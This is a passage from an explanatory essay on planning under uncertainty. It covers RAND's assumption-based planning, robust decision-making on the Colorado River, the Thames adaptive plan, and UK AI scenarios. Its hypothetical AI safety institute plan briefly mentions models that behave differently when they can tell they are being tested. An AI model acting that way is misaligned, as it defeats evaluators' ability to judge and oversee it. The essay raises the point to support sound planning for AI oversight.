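An organisation doesn't have the resources to take every action at once. Dewar and colleagues recommend delaying an action if the signposts will give enough warning to carry it out, or if it is so quick that no warning is necessary. The organisation should consider starting the remaining actions now.

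*Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains that the method deliberately leaves out the world in which every assumption holds, which planners tend to find distracting. That should help them avoid anchoring on the future they expect. (Robust decision-making later borrowed the search for a plan's weak assumptions.)

### What the Army did with the results

The method does not suit every document. RAND found few assumptions when it applied the method to an early version of the Army's equipment plan, because the plan was a ranked wish list with no limit on cost and nobody had yet had to choose between items.

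Dewar says that finding the assumption about long-range weapons led the Army to change its doctrine, which then stressed keeping the American lead. This is the clearest claim that the method changed a plan, but Dewar helped invent the method. He also dates the discovery to 1987, three years before the draft that his team's 1993 report describes. The United States kept its lead, so it is impossible to tell whether the change helped.

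RAND documented a later case more fully. In 1995 Major General John Ellerson asked it to look for weak assumptions in Force XXI, the Army's concept for using information technology to fight in the early 21st century. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, describes how they searched the Force XXI documents for sentences containing the word "will", which appeared more than 470 times in the main one. They sorted these sentences into assumptions about the world and actions the Army would take, and tried to match them. An assumption with no matching action usually meant that the Army still had a decision to make, while an unmatched action usually rested on an assumption that had not been written down.

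This produced 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions. The Army sent them to 36 of its planning units, and 30 replied. The planners widely rejected a statement that Asia would need the most attention, which had come from one person's comment on a draft.

The most serious weakness concerned what the Army called "operations other than war", such as peacekeeping. The concept's developers had assumed that the Army could always force an enemy to fight and that its objectives would be clear and achievable by ordinary military means. The planners replied that this might be true in a conventional war but not in other operations. The main document also said that these operations would need many soldiers but not where the soldiers would come from, while the developers hoped to replace soldiers with technology.

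RAND carried out only the first two steps and left the signposts, shaping actions and hedges to the Army's own planners. It also noted that the Army already knew about this weakness. Within ten years, American soldiers were fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq who avoided open battle. The Army published its counterinsurgency manual only in 2006, its first devoted to the subject in 20 years, though it may have acted on RAND's list in other ways.

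In an Army War College monograph, Echevarria found similar faults in a newer concept for rapid and decisive campaigns. Its developers had assumed that economic pressure could be part of such a campaign, although blockades and sanctions usually take a long time to work. He recommended adapting RAND's method to make developers identify and analyse their critical assumptions, which suggests that many were not doing so.

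### Evidence that the method works

In 1993 Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works. They proposed asking instead whether planners found the method useful, and by that measure they called assumption-based planning a success. But planners evidently find SWOT analysis useful too, and it is hard to show that SWOT has helped them much.

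Dewar's book lists many later users, including all four of the large American armed services, a water district and a Fortune 100 company. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues, 2008) reports on two sets of workshops that tried the method on groups who disagreed about how to fight terrorism. Dewar concedes that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented, so he offers examples. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economy would go on growing unusually fast. The planner agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had got very far. Dewar judged the company neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised, but the method failed in this case if the test is whether people revise their plans.

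None of this involves a controlled experiment, but psychologists have tested techniques that resemble parts of the method. The fifth step asks planners to treat a merely plausible failure as certain. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that had either definitely happened or only might happen, and people gave more reasons when the outcome was certain. The psychologist Gary Klein later used this result to support the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. He wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the experimenters only counted and classified the reasons and did not check whether they were right. The result supports using the fifth step to produce a longer list of possible failures, but not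 to judge which are likely.

Intelligence agencies teach analysts a "key assumptions check", which is close to the first two steps, but most experiments test a different technique, in which analysts compare several explanations with the evidence. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review, covers two early studies. In the first, structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in only one of two experiments. In the second, the technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without a background in intelligence.

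In 2018 the psychologist David Mandel and two colleagues tested intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned to compare explanations in this way. The trained analysts were better than others from the same cohort at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. These results are a reason to be cautious about structured techniques in general, but they are weak evidence about assumption-based planning, which doesn't involve estimating probabilities.

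### A plan for an AI safety institute

Suppose a government has set up an institute to test new AI models and advise ministers on their dangers. The staff review the institute's three-year plan and find three assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will give the institute access to models before release | A leading company releases a model without giving access, or allows only a few days for testing | Ask ministers for a legal right of access | Buy enough computing power to test models as soon as they are public |
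| Test results predict how models behave in use | Users report serious problems that the tests missed, or models behave differently when they can tell it is a test | Pay for research on more realistic tests | Monitor models after release, and advise ministers not to rely on tests alone |
| Progress is slow enough for yearly plans | Models master within six months a test that staff expected to last two years | Ask companies for early notice of their largest training runs | Keep a fifth of the budget unallocated, and let the director change priorities mid-year |

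The rule about timing helps the institute decide what to do first. A company could withdraw access overnight, and a new law might take two years, so the institute should start asking for the law now. It can put off other actions. For example, if it already has a monitoring team, it can wait for a signpost before moving more staff there.

Some hedges can do harm. Dewar and colleagues compare them to backing away from a wild animal, which gives you a head start but may provoke an attack. If the institute announces that it can manage without early access, companies may feel freer to withhold it.

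Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to consider one failed assumption at a time, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty assumptions can fail in more than a million ways. This advice is weaker for AI, where one cause could break several assumptions at once. Rapid progress would shorten the time for testing, make old tests less reliable, and give companies a commercial reason to refuse any delay. Three assumptions can fail in only seven combinations, so the institute could examine them all.

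### RAND's two triggers for AI

For the third assumption, the institute could borrow triggers from Sarma and colleagues, who suggest two points at which planners should revise plans based on slow progress. One is when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. The other is when AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. (Some AI companies have also set themselves thresholds, mostly for dangerous abilities.)

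By late 2026, planners could reasonably have argued that AI had already reached the first. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes converting about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. That is far more than a few weeks' work for a person. But the engineer was there to help, and Claude had a working program to copy. METR's 80% measure, for work without such help, was only about three hours in May.

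The institute could spend months arguing about whether "on their own" allows for a supervisor. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be a clear indication, so this one needs tighter wording. For example, the institute could require an AI system to work without human help and finish, in at least half of its attempts, a project that would take a skilled engineer two weeks.

The second trigger is even harder to check. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI had passed the 50% mark if measured by lines of code, but its share was only about 12% if measured by changes made without a person. Neither measure covers other research work, such as deciding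 which experiments to run. A few weeks later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to measure this, but that each may be reluctant to publish figures its competitors don't. They suggest voluntary commitments or an information-sharing agreement arranged by government. Until one exists, the institute depends on the companies' goodwill both for this trigger and for access to their models, and could lose both if relations broke down.

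### Assumptions that nobody states

Assumption-based planning can only deal with assumptions that someone puts into words. When RAND sent its list of 21 implicit assumptions in Force XXI to the Army's planners, they suggested about three dozen more. The concept's developers had not confirmed that they relied on these, so some may not belong on the list. Still, RAND's team had probably missed many, even though it knew the method better than anyone.

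Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders and telling them that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, because people like to point out what is missing. Somebody also has to take their suggestions seriously. His book opens with American officers in 1940 dismissing out of hand the idea of a Japanese air attack on the naval base in Hawaii.

Planners can also discard a tail risk after someone has stated it. If the list of assumptions gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest cutting those with the lowest risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure. But they warn against cutting early, noting that the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed unlikely enough to drop.

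The institute's own list has a gap of this kind. By planning to test models before release, the staff have assumed that the danger begins at release, but a company could use its most capable model internally for months first, or never release it. An outsider might well spot that gap, but there may be others that nobody would spot. For such surprises, Davis recommends maintaining general capabilities that could be useful in many situations. The institute's unallocated money would serve that purpose, provided ministers don't take it back at the end of a year without surprises.

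## Robust and adaptive plans for the Colorado River and the Thames

In assumption-based planning, people use judgment to decide which assumptions might fail. In robust decision-making (RDM), analysts also run a computer model thousands of times to find the conditions in which a plan fails. One of the most extensive uses of RDM in a formal government plan was a study of the Colorado River.

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 agreement gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to four upstream states, the Upper Basin, and the same amount to Arizona, California and Nevada, the Lower Basin. (One maf is about 1.2 cubic kilometres.) A 1944 treaty allotted Mexico another 1.5 maf. These shares total 16.5 maf a year, but the river carried an average of only 12.1 from 2016 to 2025. The system has kept working because the Upper Basin doesn't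 use its full share, and because two huge reservoirs, Lake Powell and, further downstream, Lake Mead, held water from wetter years.

In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, began the Colorado River Basin Study to see whether the river could meet demand until 2060. Reclamation tried RDM in a pilot project with RAND, then adopted it for the study. The work took nearly three years, according to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012). RAND's *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), by David Groves and colleagues, describes the method.

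### The Basin Study step by step

The first step in RDM is to agree on a list of goals, options and uncertainties, and on a model that connects them.

| Element | In the Basin Study |
|---|---|
| Goals | Keep the surface of Lake Mead above 1,000 feet; send at least 7.5 maf a year, averaged over ten years, from the Upper Basin to the Lower; protect hydropower, wildlife and recreation |
| Options | Save water in cities and on farms, reuse wastewater, desalinate seawater and groundwater |
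| Uncertainties | River flow, demand for water, rules for running the reservoirs |
| Model | Reclamation's simulation of the river and 12 reservoirs, month by month from 2012 to 2060 |

In the second step, analysts run the model with the existing plan in many futures. The study team had 1,959 possible sequences of river flow. Some repeated flows from the historical record, and others came from evidence about the climate of earlier centuries or from climate models. The team combined each sequence with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations, which made 23,508 futures.

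The third step is scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the results for a short description of the futures where the plan misses a goal. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts away a slice that contains few failures. For example, suppose a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 futures, and the algorithm finds that 200 of these failures are among the 250 futures with low flow and high demand. That description covers two thirds of the failures, and the plan fails in 80% of the futures that fit it.

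For the Lower Basin, the search showed that Lake Mead was likely to fall below 1,000 feet if the river's long-term average flow was under 15 maf a year and an eight-year drought had an average flow below 13 maf. These conditions could arise in a warmer climate even if rain and snowfall rose by nearly 5%. The study called this scenario Low Historical Supply because such conditions had occurred before. The Upper Basin's goal was in danger only in futures where the flow declined in ways not seen in the historical record.

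The fourth step is to design better strategies and test them in the same futures. The participants built four packages from more than 150 submitted proposals. One focused on a reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined these two, and the fourth contained only the proposals they shared. Each year in the simulation, a basin manager checked the levels of the two lakes and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next project on a list ranked by water produced per dollar.

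The reliability package and the package with everything best protected Lake Mead in futures with declining flow, and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well.

The final step is to compare what the strategies achieve with what they cost, and to go back to an earlier step if none is good enough. Here the analysts left the choice to the participants. Computers can also help invent strategies at this stage. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Colorado River Basin Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* describes a project in which an algorithm generated thousands of new rules for operating Lake Mead, and the researchers tested them in a range of futures.

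### Regret

Analysts often compare strategies by their regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future:

$$R(s,f)=\max_{s'}u(s',f)-u(s,f)$$

Here $u(s,f)$ is the value of strategy $s$ in future $f$, and $s'$ stands for each available strategy in turn. If the values are costs, regret is the strategy's cost minus the lowest cost available in that future. Suppose a small water company has three strategies. The costs below are in millions of dollars and include the damage from running short of water.

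| Strategy | Wet future | Average future | Dry future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Build everything now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build in stages as the reservoir falls | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Building in stages is never more than $1 million worse than the best strategy, though it is not the best in any of the three futures. An analyst who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose it. RDM analysts more often look for the strategy whose regret stays acceptably low in the most futures, but their choice then depends on which futures they included.

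A strategy with low regret can still be the wrong choice. If everyone had good reason to think a wet future was 90% likely, building nothing would be cheaper on average. This is why RDM analysts often show decision-makers how likely a bad future would have to be for the more cautious strategy to be worth its cost.

RAND's analysts later compared strategies for the Colorado by their regret, defined as the extra water per year that the basin would need to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. This definition counts only shortfalls, but the analysts also treated building too much in a wet future as regret. Keeping the current rules did worst when the river was low, and building everything did worst when it was high. Strategies with triggers did reasonably well in both cases, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

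Evan Bloom's follow-up research at RAND (2015) also examined how quickly a planner could learn which future was occurring. In one example, a planner in 2012 thinks there is a 25% chance that the river's flow will decline severely, and it does. By 2040 she has ruled out the futures without a decline, but still isn't sure how severe the decline is. Bloom also found that if severe decline was about 30% likely, even the study's largest package would probably fall short, and the basin would need bigger changes such as water markets or higher prices.

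### The shortages of 2021 and 2022

The drought in the study's failure scenario arrived almost immediately. From 2012 to 2021 the river's annual flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet (maf), the lowest of any ten-year period on record. The scenario's other condition, a long-term average below 15 maf, can't be confirmed until 2060, but the flow would have to average about 15.8 maf over the remaining 39 years to avoid it.

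In August 2021 Reclamation declared the first shortage in the Lower Basin's history. It cut Arizona's supply for 2022 by 512,000 acre-feet, or about 18%, with smaller cuts for Nevada and Mexico. A year later it announced deeper cuts for 2023. Rules from 2007 had set cuts for when Lake Mead fell to certain levels, starting at 1,075 feet, and these triggers worked as intended. But the rules could cut the supply of the three Lower Basin states by at most half a million acre-feet a year, and the Basin Study had projected an average gap between supply and demand of 3.2 million acre-feet by 2060. Even with the further cuts the states agreed to in 2019, the triggered cuts were too small.

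Lake Powell also needed emergency measures. If its surface drops below 3,490 feet, water can't reach Glen Canyon Dam's turbines and can leave only through outlet pipes that Reclamation does not trust for continuous use. From 2021 Reclamation released extra water from smaller reservoirs upstream, and in 2022 it also held water back in Lake Powell. That June it asked the states to cut their use by 2 to 4 maf the following year, and they missed its August deadline. In May 2023, after a wet winter, the Lower Basin states offered to save 3 maf by the end of 2026, mostly in return for federal money.

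These measures gained time but didn't refill the lakes. By the end of 2025 the reservoirs were more than two-thirds empty, according to *Colorado River Insights, 2025* (2025), which also warned that cooperation among the states might have reached its breaking point. The following winter brought the smallest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. In the spring Reclamation cut the year's releases from Lake Powell by about 1.5 maf. By August 2026 the two lakes together held only 12.5 maf. That was the least they had held since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963, according to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026).

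The Basin Study described the conditions for failure nine years before the first shortage, in terms that anyone could compare with the next decade's flows. With 23,508 futures, one was bound to resemble what happened, so the useful part was the short description of what the failures had in common. RDM wasn't the only way to identify the danger. In 2008, Tim Barnett and David Pierce of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography used an ordinary probability calculation to estimate a 50% chance that the lakes' usable water would be gone by 2021 if nobody cut their use. People did cut their use, so this forecast can't be scored, but it was a stronger warning than the study's.

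The states acted on the study only in part. They and Reclamation developed the options with the least regret, such as saving water in cities and on farms, and agreed on further measures in 2014 and 2019. Nobody adopted one of the large packages. Bloom's illustrative strategy for a future like the present one would have given the basin 2.1 maf a year by 2030 through new supplies and lower demand. The Lower Basin has agreed to save about 1.6 maf a year, but only for 2027 and 2028.

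One reason is that the simulation assumed a manager who checked the lakes each year and started the next project on the list. No such manager exists, and the seven states, 30 tribes and Mexico that have claims on the river each have reasons to want someone else to act first. An analysis that tests strategies only against different amounts of water will miss the possibility that nobody carries them out.

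### New rules for the river after 2026

The main rules for the two reservoirs expired in 2026, and Reclamation used deep-uncertainty methods to compare replacements. Its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) credits the 2012 work with RAND with bringing these methods into its long-term planning. Reclamation admits that the probability-based projections in its earlier planning did not convey the danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought. It had funded research on better forecasts since 2004, with limited improvement.

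The new analysis is smaller than the Basin Study, with 400 sequences of river flow. For each set of rules, Reclamation looked for how low the average flow in 2027–2036 would have to be for Lake Powell to probably drop below 3,500 feet at least once. That elevation is just above the critical level.

| Rules | Largest yearly cut below Lake Mead (maf) | Average flow at which Lake Powell is in danger (maf) |
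|---|---|---|
| Return to the approach used before 2007 | 0.6 | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| Preferred Alternative, as modelled | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 8.1 |

A state official can compare these thresholds with the river's record without knowing any statistics. If the next ten years are like 2016–2025, when the flow averaged 12.1 maf, Lake Powell is probably in danger under the Supply Driven rules and safe under the bottom three. Continuing the rules that were about to expire would become dangerous at exactly that average.

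Reclamation did not choose the most robust rules. Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet through 2039 in 58% of the modelled futures under the Preferred Alternative, compared with 94% under Maximum Operational Flexibility, which drew on a proposal from conservation groups. The choice is legitimate because the more protective rules require larger average cuts in water for farms and cities, and RDM is meant to help planners see such trade-offs rather than settle them. None of the rules work well in the driest futures, where Lake Mead would spend about half the time below 975 feet under the Preferred Alternative, close to the level at which Hoover Dam can no longer generate electricity.

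Reclamation's reason for thinking the Preferred Alternative safe enough is weaker. It considers failure in the next ten years reasonably unlikely because the flow that would cause it, about 10 maf, is about 15% below the driest decade on record. Although Reclamation ran its model in 400 futures, this judgment of probability relies on the historical record, and the same document reports that flows have kept setting new lows since 2000. Reclamation also expects 2017–2026 to be the driest decade yet, at about 11.5 maf, which would bring flows closer to the failure level before the new rules began.

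The conservation groups welcomed the method in their comments on the January 2026 draft. They praised Reclamation for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover, and wrote that temporary emergency measures were not a viable long-term strategy (Audubon, 2026).

The decision of 21 August 2026 set a ten-year framework of limits and procedures, within which the government expects to write new operating rules every two years. For 2027 and 2028, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), Lake Powell will normally release between 6 and 8.23 million acre-feet (maf) a year, and the Lower Basin will take 1.25 maf less each year. If forecasts show Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet, the government will consult the states about further action. Short-term rules that are regularly revised suit deep uncertainty, but the government also chose them because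 the seven states could not agree on a longer-term plan, even after the Secretary of the Interior had brought their governors together several times.

The framework already faces a lawsuit. Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) reports that the Central Arizona Project, which carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson, supported the two-year rules but objected that the longer framework could force unlawful cuts on Arizona while requiring nothing of the Upper Basin. In October Arizona, which faces the deepest near-term cuts of any state according to Heath's *Drawing a line in the sand* (2026), joined a lawsuit that Nevada had brought over how the government divides the cuts. On 6 November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026).

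The two sides disagree mainly about who should go without water, rather than about how much the river will carry. Running a model more times cannot determine who should go without. RDM handles disagreement about facts much better than disagreement about values.

### Water managers in California

Before the Basin Study, RAND tested how water managers reacted to this kind of analysis. Groves and colleagues (2008) held workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They showed participants the effects of climate change on the agency's long-term plan as a few scenarios, as forecasts with probabilities, and as RDM results, which began with the plan and showed the conditions in which it would fail.

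The agency's plan did badly when rain and snowfall declined, climate change reduced the water it imported by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater, all at the same time. RAND's analysis suggested doing more early on to save water and refill the groundwater basin, and adding other measures later if conditions got worse.

Participants found simple scenarios easier to follow, while the RDM results were harder to explain but more useful for comparing plans. None of the three presentations was best for every purpose. Parker and colleagues later found similar results with other experts. After seeing the RDM analysis, participants tended to think both that climate change could do serious harm and that the agency could do something about it.

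That second belief matters because people who see a threat but no good response may do nothing, as Beta Co.'s managers did. An analysis that pairs each danger with a response might avoid this. But the only evidence is a survey of participants in a few workshops, without a control group, and RAND was testing its own method. The participants answered at the end of a workshop, so the survey also doesn't show what the agency went on to build.

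### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from high tides since 1982. By the early 2000s, the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, needed to know whether and when to replace it. That depended on how fast the sea would rise. The agency's early worst case was a 4.2-metre increase in extreme water levels by 2100, which it lowered to 2.7 metres after further research. Its main planning assumption was a rise in sea level of about 90 centimetres.

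The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, sets out several routes for coping with rising water. If the agency had built for the worst case immediately, it might have spent billions of pounds on defences that nobody needed, but if it had planned only for a rise of 90 centimetres, it might have found out too late that this was not enough. The agency worked out how much extra water each set of defences could cope with and which others could follow it. One route improves the existing walls and barrier, while others add places to store floodwater, a new barrier further downstream, or a permanent barrage with locks. Planners can start on the cheapest route and move to another if the water rises faster, provided they decide early enough.

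Planners call this approach adaptive pathways, and Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers later turned it into a general method. To set the deadline for a decision, planners estimate when the current defences will stop being good enough, then subtract the time it takes to design, approve and build the next ones. If a new barrier takes 30 years and London needs it by 2070, the government must decide by 2040. If faster sea-level rise means London needs the barrier by 2060, the deadline moves to 2030. Planners can change the plan's dates as the water level changes, without starting again.

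To keep the dates current, the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, surge tides, river flows, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes and how much people build on the floodplain. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

A single reading can mislead planners. In the winter of 2013–14, the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any previous winter. Most of these closures were to make room for river floodwater after heavy rain, not to stop unusually high tides. An agency that reacted to every record might have rushed to build a new barrier, but the five-year review left the timetable unchanged.

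The ten-year review led the agency to publish an updated plan in 2023, which told riverside owners and councils to raise the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close on more tides, which wears out the machinery and leaves less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would allow it to stay open on smaller tides. The updated plan also calls for a decision on the barrier's long-term future by 2040, so that a replacement or upgrade can be working by 2070.

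The Thames plan passes the test of revision more clearly than any of the other cases so far. The agency wrote down what it would monitor and when it would review the plan, held the review, and moved a major deadline by 15 years. British pandemic planners left their 2011 strategy unchanged for nine years. The Thames plan also does well on the other tests, because the agency studied an extreme rise in water levels in detail and did not have to commit to one forecast.

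This success has limits. So far the agency has only changed a date, and nobody will know for years whether the owners of the river walls, many of them private, will pay to raise them on time. The agency might have brought the work forward in response to newer climate projections even without adaptive pathways, as other flood planners have. The revision also came with 27 years' notice, which politicians can accept more easily than a change that costs money this year.

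### Conditions that planners for AI lack

Both river cases had tested physical models. Engineers know how much water each lake holds at each level, they have flow records for the Colorado from 1906, and the simulation has been central to long-term planning there (RiverWare, 2026). Reclamation could not use the model to predict how much water would arrive, but it could predict fairly reliably what would happen to the lakes for any given amount. AI planners can't forecast the technology well, and they also have no tested model of what a given AI system would do to employment, crime or national security. They can still build simple models and explore them, but a failure that turns up in such a model might be due more to the model's flaws than to a real risk.

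The rivers also changed slowly. Reclamation had nine years between the Basin Study and the first shortage, and London has decades to raise its walls. A review every five years is frequent enough for the tide. If METR's main measure of AI abilities kept to its earlier pace of doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold between reviews. Planners for AI would need to check their signposts every few months and rely on responses that take weeks to carry out or have been prepared in advance.

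On the Thames, a single agency wrote the plan, monitors the indicators and runs the barrier. On the Colorado, the federal government controls the dams but has not been able to get seven states to share the losses, and warnings led to much less action than on the Thames. AI is more like the Colorado in this respect, and probably harder to coordinate, because the companies that build the most capable systems compete with one another and work under several governments.

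## The UK government's AI scenarios of 2023 and 2026

Planners can write scenarios without a tested model of how AI will affect their country, and the British government has done so twice. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote its first set in 2023 for an international AI safety summit that Britain hosted that November. It published the set in April 2025 and a replacement in June 2026. Each set has five futures for 2030, and the office wants every department to test its policies against them.

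### How the office chose five futures from 32

Scenario planning workshops usually cross two critical uncertainties to produce four scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used five uncertainties, with help from more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government.

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how much people and businesses use it, and how well countries cooperate.
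2. It described two extreme outcomes for each. Capability ran from systems that only respond to requests under human supervision to an early form of AGI that sets its own goals.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. This left 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to help the team pick five that were diverse and interesting enough.
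5. The team wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

| 2023 scenario | Capability score | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Developers release powerful open-source systems, which cause accidents and help attackers |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | A company launches what seems to be AGI, and nobody can test it for every use |
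| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Firms automate many jobs with fairly narrow systems, and the public turns against AI |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Many moderately capable systems from many countries lead to a wave of fraud and other crime |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Progress is slower than expected, and investors look elsewhere |

Building the scenarios from five uncertainties ensures that each one covers safety and international relations, whether or not a participant thinks of them. The weak point is that experts remove combinations they consider implausible, and may remove the surprise that a plan most needs to address. Some unexpected combinations did remain. The experts thought very capable AI would most naturally stay in the hands of a few rich companies, but in the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario anyone can download it.

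The vote selected scenarios for variety and interest, not likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also chose its five scenarios to provoke thought, and they range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion (*The future of AI*). This is a sensible way to choose material for a workshop. But because two of the five 2023 scenarios have a capability score of 5, a reader could easily conclude that experts thought very advanced AI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2030.

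The office put superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at every task, on a list of "wildcards" separate from the five scenarios. It considered these wildcards possible but unlikely by 2030.

### What changed by 2026

The office admitted that it had worked quickly and that parts of the first set might soon look dated. The scenario that aged worst was AI Disappoints, in which an "AI bust" in 2025 drives investors away and AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030. Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The scenario was more accurate about adoption. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it.

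(AI Disappoints was also the future that ordinary people liked best. The office had 32 members of the public discuss the first set, and one of them said approvingly that in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here".)

The 2026 report lists what else had happened since 2023:

- The length of software task that leading AI systems could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, by METR's estimates.
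- ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.
- The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.
- The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong system in January 2025 that had cost far less to train than its Western rivals, and China became the leader in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
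- The American government moved from an emphasis on safety to one on growth.

Task length rose 180-fold in 23 months, doubling about every three months. Elsewhere in the same report, the office gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have produced a task length of only about 40 minutes by February 2026. The office rightly warns that the measure covers a narrow kind of work at partial reliability, but a department that planned with the seven-month doubling time would have greatly underestimated the rise.

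The office used the same method for the second set of scenarios, which it developed with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. After comments from reviewers, it made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because a firm can use AI heavily without sacking anyone. It also rewrote all five scenarios, and an annex shows how each relates to the first set.

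| 2026 scenario (capability) | Closest 2023 scenario (capability) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (1) | AI Disappoints (1) | AI keeps improving and firms find new ways to use it; the adoption score falls from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier (1) | AI "Wild West" (3) | Progress slows down; the story gives more space to the benefits of open-weight models |
| Augmented Growth (3) | None; it replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI | New: AI can do most remote work, but people keep their jobs and the economy booms |
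| Transformation Economy (3) | AI Disrupts the Workforce (4) | The adoption score rises from 3 to 5, since mass job losses would require wide use |
| Take-Off (5) | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge (5) | Takes in the themes of Unpredictable Advanced AI; the safety score falls from 4 to 1 |

The capability scores in the two sets are not comparable. A score of 1 in the 2026 set still means AI much more capable than the systems of June 2026, so the AI in Open Frontier is not weaker than the AI in the "Wild West".

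Augmented Growth, the biggest addition in 2026, is a favourable scenario included to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The 2023 team had deliberately left out favourable futures because most of its experts thought Britain would only reach one through new policies. If every scenario is grim, a cautious policy, such as restricting AI in hospitals, will look good in all of them. Adding a favourable scenario helps a department see whether such a policy might be too cautious.

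### The lowest capability level and the results of late 2026

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, which should mark the least that AI could plausibly do in 2030. The office says that AI at that level can support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". The report came out on 15 June 2026, and by December AI had already gone beyond part of this description.

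On 16 October, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the core of a new algorithm for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT with no human input, as Anthropic describes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The puzzle is to set a list of yes-or-no switches so that many short conditions are all true. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of switches, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. The new algorithm shows that the assumption is false. OpenAI's AI also refuted it, with a computer-checked proof.

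Earlier that month OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. In December an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). In the 2026 scenarios, by contrast, AI on the slow path remains "limited at producing novel insights".

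The 3-SAT algorithm shows that AI can make a breakthrough by itself, though it did not work alone on every result. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of a conjecture in number theory, Radar Digital reported on 2 December.

The rest of the description has held up better.

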